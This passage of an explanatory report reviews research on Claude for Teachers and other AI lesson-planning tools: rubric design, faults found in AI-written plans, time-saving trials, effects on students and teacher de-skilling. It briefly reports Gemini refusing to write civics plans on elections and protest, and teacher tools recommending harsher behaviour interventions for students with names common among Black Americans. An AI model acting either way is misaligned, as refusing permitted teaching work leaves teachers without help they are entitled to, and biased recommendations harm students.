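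Nova Escola, a Brazilian education organisation, had a similar experience with its AI lesson planner. Its two experts agreed less often than chance on some criteria, and the team had to make its rubric more specific, according to *Implementing Production-Ready LLM Evaluations for AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2026), the software company ZenML's summary of a talk.

### What Learning Commons has not published

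The criteria are public, but neither Learning Commons nor Anthropic appears to have published pass rates for any of the teaching skills, or figures on how often their judge agrees with teachers. In July 2026, Learning Commons listed releasing its full evaluation harness, the software that runs and scores the tests, as one of its next steps. In late November, it still planned to publish the harness "at a later date".

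Published pass rates would also need careful reading because Learning Commons develops each skill and its rubric together. A plan that follows the skill's instructions should pass many of the criteria almost by design. Scoring plans written for the same requests without the skill would show how much the instructions add, and teachers' ratings would show whether the criteria measure what matters in a classroom.

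For now, a school that wants figures has to produce its own. Two teachers could score the same ten plans separately, discuss every criterion they scored differently, and agree on a written rule for each. They could then score ten new plans and compare their results with the judge's. The school shouldn't rely on the judge for any criterion on which it passes plans that both teachers fail.

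## Faults that studies find in AI-written lesson plans

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent study of lesson plans from Claude for Teachers. But researchers have examined plans and exercises from other AI tools, and teachers can use their findings to decide what to look for in a draft.

Most of these studies tested ordinary chatbots, often with short requests and models that are now old, so they can't show how often Claude makes the same mistakes today. Learning Commons' skills include rules against several of the faults, but without published test results, outsiders can't tell whether any of the rules work.

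### Undemanding tasks

In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) analysed 310 AI-written lesson plans for grade 8 civics in Massachusetts. In August 2024 they asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot for lessons on the state's 53 standards. They had first asked ten local history teachers how they would word such a request. Most wrote something short, so the researchers used "Write a lesson plan for", followed by the name of the standard, and a second version that asked for a "highly interactive" lesson.

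Two of the four researchers sorted all the activities by Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of thinking skills, and the other two checked their work:

| Level | Example from the plans | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Say what you know about US elections, then watch a slide presentation | 1,010 |
| Understand | Write a short reflection on checks and balances | 462 |
| Apply | Play an assigned role in a mock protest | 545 |
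| Analyse | Examine how political cartoons portray civic and private life | 85 |
| Evaluate | Judge from primary sources how far Native Americans influenced US government | 31 |
| Create | Invent a conflict between federal and state constitutional rights | 98 |

About one activity in ten reached the top three levels. The average plan had seven activities, which means many plans must have had none at those levels. In plans that did, the more demanding activity often came at the end. By the study's counts, about 25% of homework and extension tasks reached those levels, compared with 7% of classwork.

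Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference. In Gemini's plans, the share of activities at the lowest level fell from 61% to 43%, but most of the shift was to understanding and applying. The share that had students create something fell from 9% to 8%.

Every lesson needs some recall, and the study had no teacher-written plans to compare with these figures. Trust and colleagues also cite research that found that new teachers often write objectives at the lowest level, and that materials on Teachers Pay Teachers, a marketplace for lessons, are often of low to moderate quality. In *Bots and Beginners* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025), AI-generated plans scored higher than trainee teachers' plans when rated by ten social studies teacher educators. A chatbot's plan may therefore be better than one a beginner would write but worse than an experienced teacher's.

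The evidence on newer models is weak. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (Liu, 2025) compared five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the learning objectives still clustered at the two lowest levels. But the study covered only 15 plans, all on the electromagnetic spectrum, and software did the scoring. It also dates the plans to June 2025, before either model came out, so the date or the model names must be wrong. A plan with a modest objective, such as "describe the spectrum", can also still contain a hard task.

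Teachers can't rely on the verbs in a plan to spot this fault. Trust and colleagues found many activities that told students to "analyse" something but only required them to explain it or use facts the teacher had supplied. Teachers can instead ask what a student would have to say or write. In the museum lesson, "analyse the remainder" could mean copying down the 2, while "Leo says they need 16 vans. What would you tell him?" requires an argument.

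The Claude skill has rules against undemanding work. Tasks should have students explain or evaluate reasoning, and social studies questions must build towards an argument. Many of the civics plans would probably break the second rule. Anyone with a verified account could test the rules by giving Claude the same 53 requests and sorting the activities the same way, but nobody appears to have done so.

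Trust and Maloy suggested to Education Week that teachers ask chatbots for tasks at the highest levels of Bloom's taxonomy. They also suggested using a chatbot to brainstorm, for example by asking for 10 ways to teach a topic or 15 ways to improve a plan they have already written.

### Wrong answers

In *EDUMATH* (2025), Christ, Molitz and colleagues had US teachers check 3,012 maths word problems for grades 3 to 5. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model Meta released in 2024, had written each problem and its solution to fit a Virginia standard. At least two teachers from a pool of 1,372 judged each problem on whether it was solvable, had an accurate solution, suited the classroom and matched its standard.

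Of the problems, 1,552 (52%) met all four criteria. The other 48% may include problems with correct answers, because a solution with the right result but confusing steps counted as inaccurate, and the researchers let a second AI model reject problems that the teachers had approved. The first two teachers also disagreed on the overall verdict about a third of the time. Human-written problems had faults too. While preparing 1,027 of them from an existing collection, the team had to remove two that were impossible to solve and rewrite several others.

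Newer models make far fewer mistakes in maths at this level. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports tests of five OpenAI models on 287 word problems. The most recent models, including GPT-5, solved standard problems almost perfectly and correctly answered all 20 questions from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. They still had trouble when the situation in the problem was flawed or made no sense.

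Solving a problem is a different task from writing one, but the result suggests that the arithmetic on a grade 4 worksheet should now rarely be wrong. The story around it may still have gaps, such as the missing drivers in the museum problem. A teacher is most likely to notice such a gap by picturing the scene.

In other subjects, the usual risks are false facts and invented sources. According to Liu's literature review, Powell and Courchesne (2024) found both in grade 1 science plans from ChatGPT. Teachers can catch invented sources by opening every link and looking up every quotation. False facts are harder to catch when a teacher doesn't know the topic well, which is also when they are more likely to want a generated plan.

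The skill offers less protection against wrong answers and invented sources. Learning Commons' *How Agent Skills are designed* describes criteria for links to earlier standards, class discussion and the choice of diagrams, among other things, but mentions none for whether answers are correct or sources are real.

### Wrong or narrowed standards

A plan without errors can still miss the standard. Liu's review describes Baytak's (2024) study of 18 grade 7 plans that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote in four subjects. The plans' objectives were narrower than New Jersey's standards, and the plans rarely linked to any standards. The skill's rules on exact wording and, in maths, full range address both faults. A teacher can check for narrowing by underlining each requirement in the standard and finding a task for it in the plan.

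In *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models*, Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers (2025) tested whether models can tell which standard a task belongs to. The researchers, who work at the education technology company Edmentum, started with 3,011 exercises from kindergarten to grade 5 that experts had matched to the right skill. They then paired each exercise with three wrong skills: one from another subject, one from another area of the same subject, and one from the same area.

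GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, then judged whether each pair matched. In a trial on grade 2 maths, it caught 89% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected 2% of the correct pairs. In reading, it caught 81% and wrongly rejected 10%. The model also did worse in reading than in maths when it chose a skill from the full list for the grade, because reading standards overlap more in meaning.

In another test, software first narrowed the list to the skills worded most like the exercise. The right skill was among the top five more than 95% of the time. This is some of the best evidence for looking up standards before choosing one, as Claude does with the Knowledge Graph. But a shortlist can still include similar standards, such as 4.OA.A.3 and 4.NBT.B.6, and Claude would have to pick the right one.

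### Vague misconceptions

Learning Commons lists vague descriptions of student misconceptions and generic differentiation among the common weaknesses of AI-generated lessons. For example, a line such as "some students may struggle with remainders" gives a teacher nothing specific to prepare for. Learning Commons has an interest in reporting these weaknesses, because its own database is meant to fix them.

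Independent researchers have looked more at whether plans help teachers respond to students at all. According to Liu's review, Kahraman and Kıyıcı (2025) compared AI-generated middle school science plans with Turkey's national curriculum and found that the plans lacked ways to check understanding during the lesson and to adapt it for different students. In the Massachusetts study, only Gemini's usual format included a section on differentiation, and Gemini sometimes left it out.

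Teachers can check whether a listed misconception is specific enough by changing the topic. "Some students may struggle with remainders" is too vague to be useful, because it makes just as much sense with "fractions" in place of "remainders". An entry about students who find 16 remainder 2 and then answer "16 vans" makes sense only for a division problem about vans.

The skill's rule that each misconception must include a behaviour, a reason and a response could backfire outside maths, where the Knowledge Graph contains no misconceptions. For the lesson on Reconstruction, Claude must still name a specific mistake, so it has to come up with one itself. It might replace a vague line with a precise one about a mistake students don't make, and an LLM judge could pass it because it has all three parts. Teachers who have taught the topic before can check whether they have seen the mistake, but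 new teachers should treat the entry as a guess.

### Bias in who appears

Trust and colleagues also looked at whose history the civics plans included. They used a four-level scale by James Banks, a scholar of multicultural education. At the lowest level, a lesson mentions notable people from different groups. At the second, it adds content about those groups without changing the main story. At the third, students examine events from several groups' points of view, and at the fourth they act on a social problem.

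The researchers found no multicultural content in 94% of the activities. Nearly all the rest were at the second level. One reached the third, and none reached the fourth.

The 94% figure is less bad than it sounds, because it counts every warm-up and closing reflection and includes lessons on topics such as the structure of state government. Also, not everyone agrees with Banks that the best lessons lead to social action. The omissions from lessons about civil rights are harder to excuse. One ChatGPT plan on equal protection for race, gender and disability left out the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 and every landmark Supreme Court case on the subject. Plans on citizenship didn't mention when Black Americans, Indigenous people or women gained it.

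Gemini also refused to write plans for seven standards, including ones on elections and political protest. Google had restricted Gemini's answers about elections that year, so the refusals are probably a poor guide to how current models behave.

Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. Before opening the draft, a teacher can list the people, laws and events they would expect in the lesson, then check which are missing. Trust and colleagues cite a study that found teachers who adapted ready-made lessons tended to adjust them to their students' needs and abilities rather than improve the quality or diversity of the content.

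In its descriptions of the lesson planning skill, Learning Commons doesn't mention a rule about who should appear in a lesson. The social studies criterion on checking sources against each other could bring in more points of view, but Claude could meet it with two documents by similar authors.

### Bias in how tools treat students

Common Sense Media (2025), a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families and schools, assessed Google Classroom's Gemini assistant, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated the risk from such tools as moderate when schools use them without proper training and oversight. According to Education Week, some of the faults were obvious, such as stereotypes in class activities and sanitised versions of history.

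When the testers asked Gemini and MagicSchool how to respond to a student's behaviour, the tools recommended different interventions for students with names common among Black Americans than for those with names common among white Americans. Route Fifty's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media rated tools for writing behaviour plans as high risk, along with tools for writing individualised education programmes, the legal plans for students with disabilities.

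Teachers can ask the same chatbot for behaviour plans as well as lesson plans. This kind of bias is the hardest to notice because a teacher who reads one child's plan has nothing to compare it with, and the plan may look reasonable by itself. Leaving out the name protects the child's privacy and removes the most direct cue. A coach can test a tool by sending the same invented case several times under different invented names and comparing the results as a group.

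Newer versions may still have the problem. Common Sense Media (2026) found in January that Gemini for schools could still produce lesson plans with subtle biases and images that reinforced stereotypes. Its assessment didn't cover Claude for Teachers, which launched six months later.

Claude's skills for lesson preparation and checks for understanding include rules about how Claude discusses students. One rule prohibits confirming a teacher's theory about a named student, and Learning Commons lists a separate rubric for it. These rules should improve Claude's wording, but they may not prevent unequal treatment, because Claude could describe two children politely and still suggest a harsher response for one of them.

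### Ordinary chatbots and systems with more support

The civics, physics and word problem studies tested models without a database of standards or curricula. Claude for Teachers adds a database and detailed instructions, and there is a little evidence on each.

Detailed instructions probably help to a point. Liu's review describes an experiment by Dornburg and Davin (2025), who used five increasingly detailed prompts to ask ChatGPT for foreign-language lesson plans. The vaguer prompts sometimes produced plans without an assessment, while prompts that included a rubric or steps to follow produced more complete plans. Even so, the activities often didn't become more demanding as the lesson went on. The review also covers LessonPlanner, a tool that Fan and colleagues built in 2024 around an established theory of lesson design. Twelve teachers rated its plans higher for clarity, feasibility and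 alignment with objectives.

Another study, summarised by Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, found that AI-generated lessons were mostly teacher-centred and gave students few choices and little real dialogue. Better prompts significantly improved these lessons too. A skill is in effect a long prompt that the teacher doesn't have to write, so these findings make it plausible that the Claude skill produces better plans than a one-line request to a chatbot.

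There is less evidence on databases. Li and colleagues describe LANG, a system that draws on 10,000 high-quality lesson plans to make its own more accurate. They point out that such collections contain few poor or borderline plans, which makes them less useful for training software to detect faults. The Edmentum study shows that narrowing the choices helps a model match an exercise to a standard, but it didn't test whether this leads to better lessons.

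Being designed for schools is no guarantee either, since all four products in Common Sense Media's 2025 assessment were made for teachers.

### Do single lessons weaken a curriculum?

Common Sense Media also warned that AI teaching tools can "undermine curricula". The concern is that a lesson generated from a standard alone, even a good one, lacks the continuity of a good curriculum, which introduces ideas in a deliberate order, keeps the same notation and diagrams, and returns to earlier work when students are ready to build on it.

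Suppose a teacher generates a lesson on remainders three days in a row. Monday's lesson gives the answer to 130 ÷ 8 as "16 r 2". Tuesday's gives it as 16 2/8 without explaining the change, and Wednesday's introduces remainders as if they were new. Each plan could contain the exact text of 4.OA.A.3 and score well on a rubric, but the students would have to work out for themselves how the three lessons fit together.

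Existing research can't show how common this is because the studies of whole plans judged each plan separately. But Trust and colleagues noticed that the chatbots used nearly the same sequence of activities for very different topics, such as the branches of government and political protest. This suggests the plans weren't based on what a class had just done.

Anthropic presents Claude for Teachers as connected to published curricula. If Claude starts from a published lesson, it can keep that lesson's methods and its place in the sequence. The rubric also has criteria for links to earlier and later standards. A request for a "unit plan" should load the planning skill, so a teacher doesn't have to generate each lesson separately.

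This is a good answer for a teacher who uses Illustrative Mathematics and names it in the request, but a much weaker one for most others. Learning Commons describes the planning skill as a way to create a lesson "from scratch", and Claude considers a curriculum only when the teacher names or implies one. Links between standards can show that two-step problems come before multistep ones, but they are too broad to show which notation the class used on Monday.

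The harm a generated lesson does also depends on what it replaces. Trust and colleagues cite a 2024 American Historical Association study in which more than half of history teachers used materials from Teachers Pay Teachers. If a teacher would otherwise download an unrelated worksheet, a generated lesson does little harm to the curriculum and may fit it better. The objection is strongest when a school already has a well-designed programme and teachers use Claude to replace its lessons one at a time.

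Teachers can reduce the risk by starting from materials they already have. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* recommends uploading existing lesson plans and curriculum guides, where the publisher's licence allows it, before asking for anything new. The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports that more experienced teachers preferred to modify existing plans in a 2025 trial of Aila, Oak National Academy's lesson planner. Claude's skills for differentiation, lesson preparation and fixing plans all start from existing material, so they pose less risk to a curriculum than the planning skill does.

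Whichever skill they use, teachers can most easily spot a break in the sequence by comparing the week's plans side by side. If Tuesday's and Wednesday's lessons would work equally well in either order, they probably don't build on each other.

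## Effects on teachers' time, skill and students' learning

Two large randomised trials in England found that AI reduces the time teachers spend preparing lessons. The evidence that it helps students learn more is much weaker, and nobody appears to have published a trial of Claude for Teachers. Anthropic nevertheless claimed in its launch post that AI tools for teachers can improve both teaching and students' results.

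### The research behind Anthropic's claim

According to EdSurge, Anthropic cited Stanford research. This was probably *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026), because the review's conclusions closely match Anthropic's wording. Of the 818 papers searched for the review, only 20 had strong evidence of cause and effect. Most of the 20 were randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the tool. Results were mixed for AI that students use and more promising for AI that educators use.

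Eight of the 20 studies involved educators. The best known tested Tutor CoPilot, which suggests replies to human tutors while they teach online. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 US students, students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The gain was 7 points for students of less experienced tutors and 9 points for those of low-rated tutors.

Most of the other studies have even less to do with lesson planning. One tested smart glasses that showed teachers which students were stuck, and another tested automated feedback on essays in Brazil. Only one of the eight looked at lesson preparation, and it didn't measure what students learned. Anthropic's sentence is a fair summary of the review but has little bearing on Claude's main function.

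In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues in the same Stanford group published an update that added four studies of educators, bringing the total to 12. One of the four tested a general AI assistant for classroom teachers, which is much closer to Claude for Teachers than Tutor CoPilot is. Students in that study became less motivated. Anthropic's claim was still in the launch post after the company updated the post on 13 November.

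### Two English trials of lesson preparation

The only study of lesson preparation in the March review was a trial of ChatGPT in England, funded by the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) and the Hg Foundation. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran it with 259 science teachers in 68 schools over ten weeks in the summer term of 2024 (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*). Half the schools, chosen at random, used ChatGPT with an online guide, and the other half planned without generative AI. The trial covered only science lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds, and teachers recorded their preparation time in weekly diaries.

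In the last five weeks, teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 81.5 minutes in the other group. That is a saving of 25.3 minutes, or 31%. The teachers with ChatGPT mostly used it for one or two parts of a lesson, such as writing quiz questions or finding ideas for activities.

A panel of science teachers then ranked a sample of the lesson materials without knowing how their colleagues had made them. The researchers found no difference in quality between the groups. Poet and Aston, in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*, advise some caution about this result because teachers sent in fewer materials than the team had hoped. The teachers also chose which materials to send, so both groups probably sent their best work.

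The second trial tested Aila, Oak National Academy's lesson planner. Aila is the closest match to Claude for Teachers because it is designed for planning whole lessons and follows England's national curriculum. NFER ran this trial too, with 464 teachers of 7- to 11-year-olds in 108 schools during the autumn term of 2025. The comparison group agreed not to use Aila but could use other AI tools, so the trial compared Aila with whatever teachers would otherwise have used.

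The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) published the results in October 2026. Teachers in the Aila group spent two and a half hours a week on preparation, about 49 minutes less than teachers in the other group, and independent teachers judged the Aila group's materials to be no worse. The EEF gave both trials a "high" security rating, meaning that it is highly confident in the results.

But teachers didn't use Aila much. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, 81% of the group tried it, but in an average week they used it for only about 7% of lessons. Use fell over the ten weeks, as it had in the ChatGPT trial. One likely reason is that teachers seldom need to plan a whole lesson from scratch, which is Aila's main purpose. Learning Commons describes Claude's planning skill as having the same purpose,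 so Claude could have the same problem. The trial may even have overstated demand, because NFER (2025) excluded teachers who intended to use ready-made materials for all their lessons.

The saving is puzzlingly large given how little teachers used Aila. If the 7% of lessons planned with Aila had needed an average amount of preparation, cutting that time to zero would have saved only 7% of the total, but teachers saved 24%. Similarly, in the last five weeks of the ChatGPT trial, teachers used ChatGPT for 29% of lessons but saved 31% of their time.

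This could happen if teachers used AI mainly for the lessons that would have taken longest to prepare. Many schools have slides and worksheets on file, so a typical lesson may need only a few minutes of preparation while a new topic takes an hour. The diaries may also overstate the saving. Teachers knew which group they were in, and those with the new tool may have recorded slightly less time than they spent.

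From February 2027, a third English trial will give some college departments, chosen at random, a short guide to Microsoft Copilot and track teachers' planning time until May. The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend on lesson planning* also mentions lesson observations, which could show whether the teaching changes.

### The saving over a school year

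A US school year usually has about 180 days, or 36 weeks. This table multiplies each weekly figure by 36. The last two rows are teachers' own estimates.

| Source | What it covers | Saving per week | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT trial | Science lessons for two year groups | 25 minutes | 15 hours |
| Aila trial | All subjects, ages 7 to 11 | 49 minutes | 29 hours |
| Oak's own research on Aila | Lesson planning | 3.5 hours | 126 hours |
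| Gallup survey | Nine tasks, weekly AI users only | 5.9 hours | 212 hours |

The yearly figures for the trials assume that the savings measured over ten weeks last all year. Those savings might shrink, because teachers used both tools less as the weeks passed. But in the ChatGPT trial, savings rose from 27% in the first five weeks to 31% in the last five, even though teachers used ChatGPT for fewer lessons.

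The ChatGPT figure also covers only about five hours of each teacher's weekly teaching. A teacher who saved time at the same rate across 20 hours of lessons would save about 1 hour 40 minutes a week, or 60 hours a year. That estimate is probably too high, since teachers in the Aila trial, which covered every subject, saved half as much.

### Why teachers' own estimates are higher

The best-known estimate of time saved comes from Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), based on an April 2025 survey of more than 2,000 US teachers. Those who used AI at least weekly reported saving 5.9 hours a week, which Gallup described as six weeks over a school year. This is about seven times the saving in the Aila trial.

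Part of the gap arises because Gallup's average covers only teachers who used AI weekly. According to Malek Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*, only 32% of teachers did. If nobody else saved any time, the average across all teachers would be 1.9 hours. Weekly users have also chosen to keep using AI, presumably because it helps them, while the trials included teachers who tried a tool and lost interest. Gallup also asked about nine kinds of work, while the trials counted only lesson preparation.

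The trials and the survey also measured time savings differently. In the trials, teachers recorded each week how long they had spent preparing, and the researchers compared the two groups. In the survey, Fortune (2025) reported, teachers estimated the saving themselves. They had to imagine how long the same work would have taken without AI, which is difficult, especially for a worksheet they might never have made without it. For example, a teacher who used to make one version of a worksheet in 20 minutes and now makes three in the same time may feel that AI saved an hour, even though preparation takes as long as before.

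The figures for Aila suggest that teachers may greatly overestimate the time a tool saves them. When Oak launched Aila, it said that about 60 teachers had estimated that it saved them around three and a half hours a week (Booth, *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant*). Teachers in the comparison group of the later trial spent less than that on all their lesson preparation. The 60 teachers may have had more planning to do, but they would have needed to have far more for their estimate to be right.

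*Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 survey by RAND, a US research organisation, in which 53% of English, maths and science teachers reported using AI for teaching tasks. This figure is evidence of how common AI use is, but not of how much time it saves.

In a UK survey from August 2026, half of the teachers said AI had lightened their workload, but only a third said they worked fewer hours because of it, and one in ten reported a heavier workload (Kenney, 2026, *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*). Tes' *Teachers’ use of AI soars* (2026) described "rapidly fading enthusiasm" even as more teachers used AI.

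Teachers can save time on one task without working fewer hours overall. In the ChatGPT trial, they often spent the time they saved on other planning or teaching work. In the Brazilian study of automated essay feedback, teachers worked as many hours at home as before but discussed more essays individually with students. These may be good uses of the time, but a school that expects AI to reduce overtime could be disappointed.

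### Adding the time for checking

The trials measured total preparation time, so their savings should already include the time teachers spent checking and editing the AI's output. But the researchers couldn't tell whether teachers checked enough. A teacher who printed a worksheet without working through the problems would show a larger time saving than one who checked them and found a mistake.

Suppose a grade 4 teacher would take 45 minutes to plan the museum lesson without Claude. With Claude, the teacher spends 5 minutes writing the request, 20 minutes checking the draft and 5 minutes correcting and printing it, which saves 15 minutes. The checks include solving every problem, comparing the standard with the state's text and comparing the lesson with last week's. At two such lessons a week, the teacher saves 18 hours over a school year, while a teacher who skips the checks would appear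 to save 42.

If the school's textbook already has a suitable lesson that takes 15 minutes to adapt, generating a new one doubles the preparation time to 30 minutes. These figures are invented, but teachers can get their own by timing how long a few lessons take to prepare each way.

In the ChatGPT trial, teachers with less confidence in their subject saved more time than others, but Poet and Aston point out that checking for accuracy may be more work for them. Some of the time they saved could therefore come from missing errors. The blind ranking showed no overall drop in quality, but the published summaries don't give separate results for these teachers.

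*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from interviews with 13 teachers. Nine accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson planning, but none let AI draft the learning objectives. Teachers would hand over a task when they had a textbook or rubric to check the result against and knew enough to apply it. The study recommends that schools count checking as part of teachers' work and that AI tools show the relevant standard beside each output. The second recommendation would suit Claude because it looks up the standard before it writes.

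Even a specialised model needs checking. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025), expert tutors reviewed every message that an AI model drafted for maths students in five UK schools. The tutors approved 76.4% of the messages after changing at most two characters. They had to read every message to find the rest, and lesson plans are much longer than chat messages.

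### What happens to students when teachers use AI

The study most relevant to Claude for Teachers, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, took place in spring 2025 at 14 schools in a private chain in Turkey. It covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12. The researchers gave randomly chosen teachers an AI assistant for planning lessons and making materials. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers had customised it for Turkey's national curriculum.

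Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. The drop was small, but it occurred even though nobody had told the students that their teachers were using AI. It was larger among students of teachers who had already used AI heavily.

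Exam results did not change on average. But Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that among students of lower-performing teachers, achievement fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183. An outside body set and ran the schools' standardised exams, so differences in how teachers mark can't explain the fall in achievement.

The researchers identified "lower-performing" teachers by their students' marks before the trial, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. A good teacher with a weak class could therefore count as lower-performing. The harm may have more to do with students who were already struggling than with the quality of their teachers.

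The trial also can't show why motivation fell, because the researchers didn't watch lessons or examine the materials. About two-thirds of teachers' conversations with the assistant were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, and in half the conversations the teacher sent at most two messages. Sungu suspects that teachers used the results almost unchanged and lost their "personal voice". He thinks stronger teachers may have treated the AI's answer as a first draft. Kirschner, an educational psychologist who is critical of AI in schools, makes much the same argument, which is plausible but wasn't tested in the trial.

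The result may not apply directly to Claude, because the assistant used a 2024 model and had nothing like Claude's detailed teaching skills. The trial also had limits of its own. Many students scored close to the maximum on the exams, which makes gains hard to detect. Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, and if they did, the trial may have understated the effect of AI, whether good or bad.

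But the way teachers used the assistant should worry Anthropic. Claude's planning skill is designed to produce a complete set of documents in its first reply, which makes it easy for teachers to ask once and print the result. Better worksheets could avoid some of the harm if the assistant's materials caused it, but they would help less if the cause was that teachers hadn't thought through the lesson themselves.

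The other trials of tools for educators in the two Stanford reviews tested narrower products. The table compares several of their results for students with the result from Turkey:

| What educators received | Who took part | Effect on students |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested replies during live tutoring (Tutor CoPilot) | 900 tutors, US | 4 points more likely to master a topic |
| Weekly reports on students' progress | 234 home tutors, South Korea | Better academic performance |
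| Smart glasses showing which students were stuck | 8 teachers, US | Smaller learning gap between stronger and weaker students |
| Feedback on how they took up students' ideas (M-Powering Teachers) | 414 online instructors, US | A better experience of the course |
| Feedback on recorded lessons (TeachFX) | 369 teachers, US | No clear change in how much students talked or reasoned |
| Summaries of students' assignments (ASSISTments) | 874 teachers, US | More assignments completed, but scores no better |
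| Suggested comments on essays | 11 university teaching assistants, US | Better revisions, but no better on a later test |
| A general assistant for planning and materials | 193 teachers, Turkey | Lower motivation, with no average change in exam scores |

TeachFX and ASSISTments both connect to Claude for Teachers, but their trials tested the products without Claude. Two of the clearest gains came from tools for tutors, who usually teach one student at a time. Both tools, like the smart glasses, helped educators respond to particular students. A lesson plan written in advance can't do that, although Claude's review of exit tickets comes closer.

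Walker and colleagues suggest that AI is more promising for specific tasks than as a replacement for a teacher's broader judgement. This is a reasonable guess, but the trials are too few and too different from one another to establish it. None of the trials tested whether students in US schools learn more from AI-assisted lesson plans.

### Do new teachers lose out on learning to plan?

Dylan Kane, the Colorado maths teacher who questioned the value of linking AI to standards, told Langreo that AI tools can help skilled teachers a little but "risk de-skilling newer teachers". Newer teachers don't yet have the skills, so the danger is that they never develop them.

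In the museum lesson, for example, a teacher who works out the problem may notice that students can get the wrong answer by ignoring the remainder or by forgetting the five teachers. A new teacher who reads Claude's finished plan may learn about only the first mistake, because Claude lists it. If a student makes the second, that teacher has had no practice in working out what went wrong.

New teachers also have the most reason to rely on AI, since time savings in the Aila trial were greatest for teachers who were newer to the profession or less confident in their subject. The Education Endowment Foundation warned that schools should consider whether a tool encourages teachers to hand over all the thinking involved in planning, and how that could affect their expertise. Dora Demszky, a Stanford researcher quoted by Fesler and colleagues, is also worried about "skill degradation" and prefers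 tools that teach teachers, for example by giving them feedback on their own lessons.

The trial in Turkey fits this worry but doesn't confirm it, because the researchers measured students' results while teachers had the assistant, not whether the teachers had become worse at planning without it. A closer parallel is another Turkish trial in the March review, in which about 1,000 high school students practised maths with AI. Those with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance mostly avoided this harm. Teachers are trained adults, so they may not respond in the same way.

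The Tutor CoPilot trial is the best evidence that AI tools might build teaching skill. Students of the least experienced tutors gained more than average, and tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions, a habit they could keep. But the trial measured results while tutors still had the tool, so it can't show whether they learned anything lasting. Fesler and colleagues acknowledge that research hasn't yet established whether such tools build skill or dependence.

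How AI affects a new teacher's skill may also depend on what the teacher would do without it. Someone who would otherwise plan with an experienced colleague could miss out on more learning than someone who would download a worksheet. New teachers could also learn from a good AI-generated plan if they study and change it.

Claude for Teachers has a planning skill that does most of the work for the teacher, and a lesson preparation skill that has the teacher interpret samples of student work first. The second seems much more likely to build a new teacher's judgement, though nobody has published a test of either. Training could also help. Anthropic offers teachers a free AI course, but Gallup (2026) found that most US teachers receive limited guidance on using AI.

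A proper test of Kane's worry would follow two groups of new teachers for at least a year, one with Claude and one without. Then, without AI, both groups would plan a lesson and respond to unfamiliar student work, and assessors who didn't know which teachers had used Claude would judge the results.

### The planned evaluation in Detroit

Anthropic announced at the launch that it would pilot an evaluation of Claude for Teachers in the Detroit Public Schools Community District. It plans to work with teachers there to study the tool's effect on "educator wellbeing and practice". It hasn't named the researchers or said how many teachers will take part, how long the study will last or how it will measure wellbeing and practice. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published any results.

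It is also unclear whether the evaluation will have a comparison group. Without one, it would be hard to separate Claude's effect from everything else that happens during a school year. Suppose teachers rate their stress at 7 out of 10 in January, when they are writing reports, and at 6 in May. Claude might have helped, or stress might have fallen by the same amount in schools that didn't use it. If the teachers are volunteers, they may also be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. Randomly choosing which schools start first would deal with both problems, and the others could get Claude a term later.

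Anthropic hasn't mentioned students' results as part of the evaluation. If the evaluation measures only teachers, it could miss the kind of harm found in the Turkish trial. Teachers in that trial did not, on average, change their minds about whether AI helps or harms learning, so a survey of teachers alone would probably not have revealed that their students were less motivated. The effect was small enough that detecting it required results from more than 2,800 students, so a pilot with a few dozen teachers might miss a similar effect even if it tested their classes.

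Better teaching practice wouldn't by itself show that students learn more. In the TeachFX trial, automated feedback led teachers to ask 20% more questions that probe students' thinking, but the researchers found no clear improvement in students' reasoning.

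## How a school or district can decide whether to adopt it

Mark Racine, the former technology leader for Boston's public schools, welcomed the added competition Anthropic brought to K-12 but told Langreo that the company had decided to "completely skip over the role of district leaders" in vetting AI tools. Districts are now deciding which of the many products they took on during the pandemic to keep, with tighter budgets and more worries about security and screen time. A free tool that teachers can sign up for on their own makes those decisions harder.

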